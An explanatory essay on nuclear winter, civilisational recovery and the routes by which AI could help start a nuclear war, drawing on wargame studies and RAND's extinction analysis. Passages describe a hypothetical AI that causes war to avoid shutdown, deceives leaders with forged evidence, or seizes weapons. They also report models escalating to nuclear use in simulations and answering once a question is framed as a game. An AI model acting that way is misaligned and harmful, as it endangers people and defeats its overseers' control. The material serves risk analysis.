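Rodriguez puts the chance of recovery at 97% to 99.99%. The weakness of this calculation is that it assumes only natural extinction can prevent recovery, which leaves out the possibility that people survive for hundreds of thousands of years without ever industrialising again. Rodriguez has since become more worried about such stagnation, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

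#### Depleted fuels

Industrial societies have already used much of the coal, oil and phosphate that was easiest to reach, so a second industrial revolution would have to start with more expensive energy and fertiliser. In the worst case, the economy would never grow faster than the population, and people would stay poor.

Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding civilisation, is more hopeful. In one of the interviews collected in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse*, he discusses how people could recover without much coal or oil. Recovery would also depend on who survived. Australia produces more than three times as much energy as it uses, so Australians might have plenty of fuel within reach even if most of the world did not.

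#### Lasting bad institutions

A recovered civilisation could also be worse than the present one. The philosophers William MacAskill and Nick Beckstead have argued that it would probably be less democratic, and MacAskill also expects less trust and cooperation. In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) considers this too confident. He had an AI model, Claude, assess 74 major civilisations and found about four independent origins of democracy, which suggests democracy is rare but not a unique accident. He calls this weak evidence because both the scores and the judgements about independence are debatable.

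He also describes how a temporary decline could become permanent. If people with worse values built the first very powerful AI systems, the systems might preserve those values indefinitely.

No global industrial civilisation has ever collapsed, so all these arguments rely on loose comparisons. When past societies fell, other societies kept their farms, tools and trade, and the survivors could learn from them.

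### How a low extinction risk can leave a larger existential risk

Suppose that Oman's higher figure is right and a 150 Tg winter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that, if people survive, there is a 1% chance that they never recover. The total risk of existential catastrophe is then

$$0.0001 + 0.9999 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0101$$

or about 1%, a hundred times the risk of extinction. With Rodriguez's range for recovery, the total would lie between about 0.02% and 3%. Nearly all of that spread comes from the part of the problem that researchers understand least, so more precise estimates of extinction would barely narrow it.

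Some of the people most sceptical about extinction accept this. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* estimates a very low risk of extinction in the near term, but calls it "a crucial consideration" whether that risk is a good guide to the long-term harm. In two models that David Denkenberger published in 2022, the estimated loss of humanity's long-term value after a full-scale nuclear war is 24% and 7%. These figures can include partial, lasting damage as well as total failure, so they are not probabilities of existential catastrophe. They are also far larger than estimates that count only extinction would be.

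## How AI could bring about a nuclear war, and what kind of war

A nuclear winter requires burning cities, and the number that burn in a nuclear war depends on how the war starts, which weapons survive its opening hours and where leaders aim them. That number might be very small. AI could help cause a war in several ways, which lead to wars of very different sizes.

### Weapons, targets and soot

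Strategists distinguish attacks on an enemy's weapons and bases (counterforce) from attacks on its cities (countervalue). Attacks on cities produce far more soot, but the two kinds overlap because ports, airfields and command posts are often close to cities. In the National Research Council's 1985 scenario, 23% of the explosive power fell in or near large urban areas.

As a rough guide to scale, suppose a 150-kiloton weapon burns 100 square kilometres of a city with 20 kilograms of fuel per square metre, a typical American value. Under the Rutgers-Colorado group's assumptions, about 32,000 tonnes of soot reaches the upper air. Under other published values, in which less of the fuel burns, the fire produces less soot and rain removes more of it, the figure is about 2,200 tonnes. A hundred such fires would inject between 0.2 and 3 million tonnes (Tg) of soot.

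It also matters whether the weapons go off in one exchange or several. Each pause gives leaders a chance to stop, and there is little left to burn when a second weapon hits a burned district. The delay itself matters less, because soot lasts so long in the stratosphere that exchanges a few weeks apart have nearly the same combined effect as a single large one.

### Misleading advice and false warnings

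The most widely discussed danger is that AI misinforms the people who decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In the Arms Control Association's editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, argues that AI will shorten the time for human judgement and may give commanders a ready-made menu of responses that omits the more creative ones. Leaders under stress may also trust a machine's analysis over their own, a tendency called automation bias.

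The best evidence for this route predates modern AI. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. A false report of hundreds of missiles from a future system, with a fluent explanation of why the data were reliable, would be harder to dismiss.

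AI could also catch such errors by comparing data from more sensors. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) lists better strategic warning as a benefit of AI, and new vulnerabilities and a higher risk of inadvertent escalation as dangers. Nobody outside the militaries can tell whether the benefit outweighs the dangers.

A false warning could start a very large war. A leader who believes that missiles will land within minutes has no time to design a limited response and would probably choose from existing plans. Those plans are secret, but they presumably include many weapon sites and command posts as well as targets in cities. The number of warheads on high alert, 2,100 to 2,200, is roughly the most that could be used in the first hour or so. Bad advice in a slower crisis is more likely to lead to a small first use, such as a few weapons against troops,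 because leaders still have time to choose.

### Surveillance and the temptation to strike first

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, so countries hide some of their weapons in submarines and on mobile launchers. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND argued in 2018 that AI could make these weapons vulnerable by finding launchers in large amounts of satellite and sensor data. A country that feared being tracked this way might fire its weapons early rather than lose them, even if the tracking did not work.

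The attacker's task is very hard. If a country has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

or 0.6%. On average five would survive. Even at 99% per launcher, at least one would survive nearly two times out of three. A cautious leader would not attack on those odds. The greater danger is a leader who already thinks war is certain and wants to reduce the damage, or one who fears that the other side is thinking this way.

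A disarming first strike would mainly hit silos, bases and launchers, many of them far from cities, so most of the soot would come from the retaliation. A nearly successful first strike would therefore produce much less soot than a failed one, because the attacked country would have few weapons left to burn the attacker's cities.

Kimball also warns that autonomous weapons with AI-chosen targets could hit nuclear sites during a conventional war and provoke a nuclear response. He writes that India attacked such sites in its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so such an attack does not automatically start a nuclear war, but one case is weak evidence of how a country would respond to another attack.

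### Cyberattacks on command systems

A cyberattack could cut leaders off from their forces, feed them a false warning or, in the worst case, launch a weapon. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment argued in 2018 that many satellites and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker who attacked them only to win a conventional battle could therefore appear to be preparing a nuclear strike.

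AI makes cyberattacks on nuclear command systems more worrying because it lets attackers work faster and at lower cost. Attackers already use AI models in ordinary cyberattacks, but there is no public evidence that anyone has used one to break into a nuclear command system. Losing contact with weapons does not by itself lead to war. In 2010 a hardware fault cut off 50 American nuclear missiles for about an hour without starting one. But that was in peacetime, and during a crisis the same fault could have looked like the start of an attack.

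If hackers managed to launch weapons directly, they would probably control only a few. They could cause far more damage by blinding or deceiving a government, because it might respond with its full war plan. That war would produce about as much soot as one started by a false warning.

### War over AI itself

States might also fight over who gets the most powerful AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a country close to AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first through spying and cyberattacks and later, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They hoped this threat would deter reckless projects. Critics could reply that it gives rivals a reason to start a war they would otherwise avoid. Both arguments are theoretical, since no country has yet bombed another's data centres to stop an AI project.

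Nuclear weapons would be used late in such a conflict, if at all, because conventional weapons can destroy a data centre. The first nuclear strike might involve a handful of weapons, and the war could go through several rounds. Hendrycks and his co-authors also recommended building data centres far from cities, which would limit both fires and direct deaths.

A government convinced it is about to lose permanently might keep escalating. The most likely opponents, the United States and China, have fewer warheads between them than the United States and Russia. But many Chinese cities are dense and therefore probably hold more fuel per square metre than American ones, so fewer weapons could still produce a lot of soot.

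### An AI that seeks war

In the last route, an AI deliberately tries to cause a nuclear war, perhaps to remove people who could shut it down. The argument comes from researchers who fear losing control of AI systems more capable than people. Kimball also expects self-improving AI agents to increase the risk of catastrophe. There is no direct evidence of an AI with this goal. A war would destroy the power stations and chip factories that an AI depends on, so most conceivable AIs would have a reason to avoid one until they could manage without human industry.

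How much soot a nuclear war started by an AI would produce depends on whether the AI also controls the weapons. If it only tricked governments into war, for example with forged evidence of an attack, generals would choose targets from their own plans, and the result would resemble a war started by mistake. An AI that controlled the weapons, a case RAND has studied, could aim at the cities that burn best, wait for the strong sunlight of late spring and attack the Southern Hemisphere too. Those choices would remove several of the reasons for expecting people to survive.

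The table applies the soot range per weapon from above to four illustrative wars. The numbers of weapons are assumptions, not forecasts.

| Illustrative war | Weapons on cities | Soot injected |
|---|---|---|
| Limited nuclear use in a war over AI | 10 | 0.02–0.3 Tg |
| First strike on hidden forces, with 100 surviving weapons fired at cities | 100 | 0.2–3 Tg |
| False warning or blinded command, with 2,000 weapons fired, a quarter of them at targets in or near cities | 500 | 1–16 Tg |
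| Deliberate attack on cities with 2,000 weapons | 2,000 | 4–64 Tg |

The upper ends err on the high side, because average American fuel loads are too low for a typical firestorm and some burned areas would overlap. Denser cities would raise the figures. Even so, going from 10 weapons to 2,000 increases the soot estimate 200-fold, whereas the disagreement about fires changes it about fifteenfold for any given war. An assessment that settles the soot dispute but doesn't specify the kind of war can therefore still be wrong by a large factor.

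Xia and colleagues estimate that 16 Tg of soot, the top of the range for a war started by a false warning, could starve more than 900 million people if trade stopped, which is still far short of extinction.

### Language models in simulated crises

Some researchers have tried to find out how AI systems would behave in a crisis by having language models play national leaders. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run invented countries and found that most escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a clear pattern. In rare cases, they used nuclear weapons.

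The best-known recent study is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). It had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. The scenario set a deadline in 12 of the games.

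Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out strategic nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents, giving nuclear-level actions a 5 to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. The opponent never learned that this was unintended.

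At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games.

| Share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of threatening strategic strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out strategic war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than any other model's. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

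The 95% figure is less alarming for nuclear winter than it sounds, because tactical weapons aimed at troops in open country start few city fires. GPT-5.2 described one planned attack as limited to military targets in the disputed territory, away from population centres. All-out strategic war, which would burn cities on a large scale, came up only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice. Gemini also once threatened to launch everything at the enemy's population centres, so the models differed in their choice of targets as well as in their readiness to escalate.

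A newer test gives much lower rates. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, with real countries in the decision-maker's role. The researchers asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, though it was also the model most likely to avoid escalation altogether.

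Part of the gap between 1.9% and 95% is arithmetic. Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts whole games, each with about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision independently had a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.019)^{31} \approx 0.45$$

or 45%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the different models and scenarios, and from the way each side's moves provoked the other.

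### Why the games are a weak guide to real decisions

The rules of Payne's game favour escalation. The side that takes the more aggressive action gains territory, and a large enough lead wins. Some scenarios also told a player that its opportunity might not come again. A real leader has to think about dead citizens and a ruined country, which the game represents mostly as losses of military strength. Payne had no human players in the same game for comparison, so the 95% figure does not show that models are more warlike than people. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence. They found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, but their game had no nuclear options.

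The models may also behave differently because they are playing a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a contest in which only one side has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins outright. Several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine play when the same choice is presented as a move in an academic game. Some of them recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues.

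Answers also vary from one run to the next. In the benchmark, a model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three chose them more often when given extra sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike. If a model's advice depends this much on wording, its advice in a real crisis is hard to predict.

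That instability is also a reason for concern, because a military planner might well describe a real crisis to a model as a scenario to analyse, which is close to the framing that gets around refusals. Real crises also have deadlines, and GPT-5.2 would have looked safe to anyone who had tested it only without deadlines. The experiments are most useful as a warning about careless use of AI advice. They do not give a probability of nuclear war, because no government has said it would let a language model decide, and the effect of bad advice depends on whether anyone follows it.

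### Human control of nuclear launch in late 2026

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* shows that these seven states' commitments differ in scope. In May 2026 the United States reaffirmed that it would keep a human "in the loop" for both informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2024 joint statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping covered only the decision to use the weapons. China said in 2025 that people must bear ultimate responsibility and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control.

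Donald Trump and Xi have since gone further on military AI in general. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. His account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

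The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems on 1 December 2025, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). It demands human control and oversight of these systems and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that affirm this. No nuclear-armed state voted for it, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research institute in Singapore. The United States and Russia had opposed it in committee (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

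At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

Most of these commitments address an AI that launches weapons by itself. They do much less about a president who orders a launch because of a false warning, a government that fears for its hidden submarines, or a war over data centres, because a person is in control in all three cases. The United States' promise to keep people involved in informing the president comes closest to covering bad advice, but a person who passes on a machine's mistake would still satisfy it. Human control also has no agreed definition, and Kimball notes that the nuclear-armed states have not held sustained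 talks on how to put the principle into practice.

Kimball proposes a formal, ideally binding commitment by the major nuclear powers, and automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants states to give up plans for prompt retaliation. That change could do the most to prevent nuclear winter, because prompt retaliation could turn a false warning into a war that burned hundreds of cities before anyone discovered the mistake.

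## RAND's study of whether AI could use nuclear weapons to end humanity

In May 2025 RAND, an institute best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published the most detailed attempt so far to work out whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, concluded that an AI probably could not, even if it controlled every warhead in the world. The conclusion looks sound, but it covers only literal extinction, by one method, with arsenals of roughly today's size.

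### The question RAND asked

Vermeer's team tried to refute its own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. One convincing scenario would be enough to refute it. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that the researchers thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for an AI to wipe out with any tools it might have.

Failing to find such a scenario is only weak evidence that none exists, because somebody else might still think of one. The word "conclusively" also sets a high bar, since it excludes a plan with a one in twenty chance of killing everyone, which would be among the worst dangers humanity has ever faced. The team distrusted numerical forecasts of extinction and described its findings in words such as "plausible", so they are hard to use in a calculation of risk.

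The researchers asked only whether an AI could use nuclear weapons to end humanity, not whether it would try, so they didn't have to guess what future AIs might want. This approach also makes a negative answer more useful than a positive one, because motives don't matter if no attacker could succeed.

RAND's researchers examined three methods. The table draws on Vermeer's article and on passages from the study quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

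| Method | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Probably not | Too many people live too far apart, and the weapons would make too little soot and fallout |
| Pathogens | The team could not rule it out | Isolated communities would survive unless the AI also reached them |
| Heating the planet with very potent greenhouse gases | Yes, in principle | Someone would have to make the gases on a huge scale without being stopped |

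The team said the third case could refute its hypothesis, though what AI would contribute was unclear. Nuclear weapons worried the researchers least of the three possible means of extinction.

### Blast and fallout from every warhead

The study covers three ways AI might lead to nuclear use. A government might give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might take control of the weapons without permission. Which of these happens hardly matters for the extinction question, because Vermeer assumes the worst outcome, in which the AI can launch all of the nine nuclear-armed states' 12,000-plus warheads. This assumption overstates how many an AI could launch, since about a fifth of today's warheads are retired.

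Vermeer still expects that the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter together would not cause extinction. The study's conclusion is slightly firmer than his article's. According to The Sociable, the team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints" and cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

People are too dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone directly. Vermeer writes that there are also too few warheads for fallout to irradiate all of the world's usable farmland. RAND had published figures on this a year earlier in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which covered six threats for the US Department of Homeland Security after Congress ordered such an assessment. Moon and Edward Geist worked on the part about nuclear war, and Lathrop on the part about AI.

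Willis and colleagues cite a 1976 estimate by the physicist Bernard Feld that a ground explosion with one megaton of fission energy would spread lethal fallout over about 2,500 square kilometres. Covering the world's land would therefore take 60,000 such explosions, and even then people in good shelters might survive. If today's 12,187 warheads average 100 kilotons, Feld's figure implies that they could cover about 3 million square kilometres, or 2% of the land. Ladish's method, described earlier, gave 7%, but both areas are far smaller than the world's farmland.

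Some fallout also spreads around the whole planet. In the early 1960s, scientists estimated that 92 megatons of fission explosions had given people an average dose of 98 millirem, or about 0.1 rem. If the dose rises in proportion, today's warheads would deliver

$$0.098 \times \frac{1{,}219}{92} \approx 1.3 \text{ rem}$$

on average, even if all their energy came from fission. A lethal dose is about 500 rem, nearly 400 times as much. People downwind of the explosions would receive far more than the average, but this kind of fallout could not kill people everywhere.

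### Soot compared with the asteroid impact

Vermeer's argument about nuclear winter is that an AI could burn the most fuel-rich places on Earth and still produce less soot than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The 2024 assessment shows how RAND makes this comparison. Willis and colleagues imagine a war in which 50 bombs of 15 kilotons hit every city with at least 10 million inhabitants. There were 31 such cities in 2016. From Toon and colleagues' 2007 study they take a maximum of 5.22 Tg of soot per city, which gives

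$$31 \times 5.22 \approx 162 \text{ Tg}$$

RAND rounds the war's soot up to "less than 165" Tg and assumes that 80 to 100% of it reaches the stratosphere. For the asteroid impact, RAND uses an estimate of 750 to 2,500 Tg in the stratosphere, well below the 15,000 Tg that Bardeen and colleagues simulated. The lower estimate makes the war look larger by comparison, but the impact still produces 5 to 15 times as much soot.

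RAND calculates the soot under both the Rutgers-Colorado and Los Alamos groups' assumptions, without trying to settle their dispute. If only 6% of the soot reaches the stratosphere, as in Reisner's simulation, the total there is less than 10 Tg. Willis and colleagues also cite the Livermore fire simulations and Xia's famine study, but their argument about extinction does not depend on them. If the severe estimate falls short of the impact, the milder one does too.

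This is a sensible way to handle the disagreement, but the lower figure is doubtful because it combines two numbers that should not be combined. Reisner's 6% comes from a suburb with little fuel, while the 5.22 Tg assumes extremely dense cities, where more intense fires would lift a larger share of their soot. The mistake matters little for an extinction assessment, which depends on the upper figure.

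#### Whether 165 Tg is really a worst case

The more serious problem is that an AI with every warhead could produce more than 165 Tg of soot. RAND's imagined war uses 1,550 small bombs, about an eighth of the world's warheads by number, and spares every city with fewer than 10 million people. In a footnote, Willis and colleagues acknowledge that the soot could reach the level of the impact if every city of more than a million people burned as badly as the worst case. They call this implausible but do not calculate how implausible.

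The Rutgers-Colorado group's values provide a rough check on RAND's figure of 5.22 Tg of soot. If 1.6% of burned fuel ends up as soot in the upper air and each person accounts for 11 tonnes of fuel, producing that much soot requires burning all the fuel for about 30 million people. Very few cities are that large. A city of one million could supply only about 0.18 Tg, a thirtieth of that amount. Producing 750 Tg, the low end for the impact, would require burning the homes, workplaces and belongings of more than 4 billion people, about half of humanity.

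RAND's conclusion therefore holds, but for a slightly different reason from the one it gives. The limit comes more from the amount of fuel than from the number of warheads. This also answers the objection that people cannot predict what a superintelligent attacker would do, since even that attacker could not burn more fuel than exists.

#### What the comparison can establish

The impact is a useful comparison but provides an imperfect threshold for human extinction. Nobody knows how much soot would kill everyone. Since soot may not have been the only cause of the dinosaurs' extinction, 750 Tg could be too high or too low.

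For plants, the difference between 165 Tg and 750 Tg of soot is greater than the masses suggest, because the remaining light falls steeply as soot is added. If pure soot covered the globe evenly and the sun were overhead, 165 Tg would let through about 13% of the direct light and 750 Tg about 0.01%, based on the absorption value from the 5 Tg climate simulations. So much soot would clump together and absorb less per gram, which would narrow the gap. Still, losing most of the light would be disastrous for farming, but photosynthesis would stop only if practically all of it were lost.

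RAND's figures do not show who would survive 165 Tg of soot. Estimating survival requires evidence about food and refuges, such as the studies of New Zealand and Australia. Willis and colleagues rely partly on a remark by Robock, who has long warned of severe nuclear winters. He expected civilisation to end but thought "we probably couldn't make ourselves go extinct that way". Although this is a judgement and not a calculation, it carries some weight because he accepts the larger soot estimates.

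### Four things the AI would need

The 2025 study also identifies four capabilities that an AI would need to cause extinction by any of the three methods:

1. It would have to acquire the goal of killing everyone.
2. It would have to control the physical systems involved, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons.
3. It would have to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing for long enough.
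4. It would have to keep working without people to maintain it.

Vermeer's team thinks an attempt would fail if any of these was missing. Having all four would not guarantee success, and the team thinks an AI that had them would probably still fail to end humanity with nuclear weapons. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

An AI able to run power stations and factories without people would probably also be good at controlling weapons and deceiving their owners, so the four capabilities could arrive together. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent.

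The fourth is especially difficult for an AI that used nuclear weapons, because it would still have to kill the last survivors after a war that had wrecked much of the industry it needed.

Vermeer writes that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, because the first requirement is a deliberate goal. A nuclear war could start by accident, and Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that present AI systems could help cause one by speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis. The two claims are compatible. This kind of AI-caused war needs the fewest new capabilities, but RAND considers it the least able to end humanity.

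### The exception in the 2024 assessment

In 2024, Willis and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about nuclear war without assuming that an AI was in charge. They found that no plausible use of present or past arsenals was likely to cause extinction unless scientists had overlooked some much deadlier effect.

But they added that nuclear weapons might kill everyone if someone designed and used them for that purpose. The strategist Herman Kahn called such a weapon a "doomsday machine", thought it physically possible and suggested that a government might try to build one. Willis and colleagues consider it conceivable but unlikely that anyone will create an arsenal designed to threaten human extinction. This exception matters more for AI than for ordinary wars, because a government that built such an arsenal would endanger its own people, which would not deter an AI that wanted everyone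 dead.

The exception concerns fallout more than soot, because building more weapons would increase the amount of radioactive material but not the amount of fuel in cities. Willis and colleagues estimate that the US and Soviet weapons industries of the Cold War could have produced 60,000 one-megaton weapons. An AI would have to gain control of a similar industry and run it for years without anyone stopping it. By then it would probably have other ways to kill people, but the possibility shows how much the 2025 finding depends on the assumption that an AI would be limited to existing arsenals.

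RAND's 2024 document is also inconsistent. A heading in the nuclear chapter calls extinction unlikely, yet the summary lists human extinction as something that "severe ecological damage" from a nuclear war could cause. The chapter deserves more weight because it gives the reasoning. It also warns that important scientific uncertainties remain, so nuclear war can't yet be dismissed as an existential risk.

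Other researchers still describe nuclear war as an extinction threat. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) covers a *Lancet* study that identifies both as threats this century, though unlikely ones. That need not contradict RAND, since a real threat can have a very low probability.

### Objections to the 2025 study

#### Collapse does not count

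Vermeer writes that a global catastrophe or collapse of society "was not enough for us". Many people who worry about AI define "doom" more broadly. Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that the word may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

RAND's narrow definition is reasonable and makes the question much clearer, but it leaves out what may be the larger part of the existential risk from nuclear war. Vermeer says that survivors could reconstitute the species, which is different from rebuilding an industrial civilisation. The 2024 assessment gives a reason to worry that they would struggle to rebuild. In the 1960s, the American defence analyst Alain Enthoven calculated that a strike that killed 25% of the Soviet population would destroy 50% of Soviet industry. Survivors would have about a third less industry per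 person than before, even if they had enough to eat.

#### The AI could act again

A single nuclear winter might be only the first stage of an attack. If 8 billion people suffered three successive catastrophes, each of which killed 99% of those still alive, the number left would be

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01^3 = 8{,}000$$

No single catastrophe in this sequence comes close to causing extinction, so evidence that some people would survive one nuclear winter does not show that humanity would survive a determined campaign.

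Vermeer's team accepts much of this. They included their fourth requirement because the AI would need to take follow-up action. They also warn, in a passage quoted by The Sociable, that survivors of a collapse would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people were left to sustain the species.

The multiplication above exaggerates the danger. Survivors of the first catastrophe would mostly be the people who were hardest to reach, had the best food supplies or were best prepared, so a second one of the same kind would probably kill a smaller share. Much of the arsenal and the most flammable cities would also be gone. An AI that could keep hunting survivors for years would need working machines and an industry to supply them. Those machines would then be the main danger, and nuclear winter would only have weakened the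 survivors.

#### Methods could be combined

RAND assessed nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases separately, but the team writes, "Realistically, a capable adversarial actor might choose to employ multiple methods together". It adds that a pathogen might not have to kill quite so large a share of people if a nuclear attack accompanied it.

This makes the nuclear finding less reassuring. A method that cannot cause extinction alone can still raise the chance that another succeeds, for example by destroying hospitals and governments. But the same people might survive both a nuclear war and a pandemic, because remote islands offer protection from both fallout and infection. Combining methods is most dangerous when the second reaches places the first spares, and nuclear winter mostly spares places that are already isolated.

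Even within the nuclear case, the harms could interact. Willis and colleagues mention an old suggestion that fallout could kill birds and mammals but spare insects while fires destroyed vegetation, together doing more harm than any of these effects alone. They report that analysts disagree about how alarming this is. Adding up the separate effects of blast, fallout and soot cannot settle that disagreement.

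#### Taking control might come first

Some critics argue that RAND studied the wrong kind of attack. An AI that wanted power would not have to kill everyone at once. It could take control of society by force, threats or persuasion, with relatively few deaths, and decide later what to do with people. If it decided to kill them, it could take as long as it liked and would not need nuclear weapons.

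This is a good reason not to treat the study as a general estimate of extinction risk from AI. It does little to weaken the nuclear finding, because an AI that could threaten people into submission would not need to burn their cities. It could still use nuclear weapons as a threat, but without large fires there would be no nuclear winter.

### Vermeer's policy advice

Vermeer does not think his findings justify stopping AI development. He argues that people value the benefits of AI too much to give them up over a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommends AI safety research because it would also reduce smaller, more certain harms. This position weighs AI's benefits against its risks, and the nuclear calculations do little to support or undermine it. Someone who accepted all the soot estimates could still favour a pause because of pathogens or loss of control.

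His advice to reduce the number of nuclear weapons is more firmly connected to the nuclear case. Modest cuts might hardly change the chance of extinction, which RAND already considers very low. But if a false warning started a war, they could limit how many cities burned and therefore how many people starved.

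## What expert panels and forecasters conclude

RAND's researchers distrusted numerical forecasts of extinction, and the scientific panels that study nuclear war also avoid them. Forecasters give numbers, some to three decimal places, but base them on little physics. An assessment of extinction risk needs both the physics and the numbers, but the panels and the forecasters have so far had little contact.

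### The National Academies review

The US Congress ordered the review in its defence authorisation act for 2021, and the National Academies published it in June 2025. The committee first used classified information to check how modellers calculate the particles that nuclear explosions and fires release. It then reviewed the unclassified research on every later step, from smoke plumes to food and public health. It ran no simulations and did not estimate the effects of any particular war. Fallout was outside its mandate, so the review does not cover every way a nuclear war could kill people.

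The National Academies committee proposed four hypothetical nuclear wars for other researchers to model. It based them on current arsenals and assumed that countries would aim mainly at military targets, most of them outside cities.

| War | Warheads | In or next to cities | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | 2,000 | 400 | 1,600 |
| United States and China | 400 | 180 | 220 |
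| India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 | 130 |
| One explosion, to show resolve | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third column matters most for soot. The Rutgers-Colorado and Los Alamos groups have argued about a war in which 100 bombs hit Indian and Pakistani cities, but the committee's version has only 20. Even at the high estimate of 0.05 Tg of soot per bomb, 20 bombs would inject only about 1 Tg.

The war with China has a fifth as many warheads as the war with Russia, but it could produce about as much soot. Warheads that explode in or near cities total 84 megatons in the Chinese case and 88 in the Russian one, because the committee assigns larger weapons to the cities in the Chinese case. If the burned area grows in proportion to yield, the earlier range for a 150-kiloton weapon gives roughly 1 to 19 Tg of soot for either war, far below the 150 Tg in the most severe famine estimate.

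The committee's war scenarios are starting points for research, not predictions. The committee assigned them no probabilities and warned that the real number of warheads could be more than double or less than half its figures. A leader seeking revenge might also target cities, as might an AI trying to kill as many people as possible.

#### How the uncertainty accumulates

The National Academies consider climate simulations relatively robust. They have much less confidence in what is known about targeting, fires, ecosystems and society, and they point out that governments most need to plan for the areas that are least understood.

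The committee also stresses that uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. Suppose an estimate multiplies four quantities, each of which could be three times too high or too low. If all four errors go in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 81. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the combined factor is typically

$$3^{\sqrt{4}} = 9$$

This is why a close match between two climate models does little to narrow the range of possible death tolls.

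The committee's claim that overall uncertainty always increases from one step to the next is slightly too strong. For very large amounts of soot, uncertainty shrinks at the climate step because tripling the soot only about doubles the cooling. For smaller amounts, it can grow, as it did in the Canadian simulations.

#### The call for model comparisons

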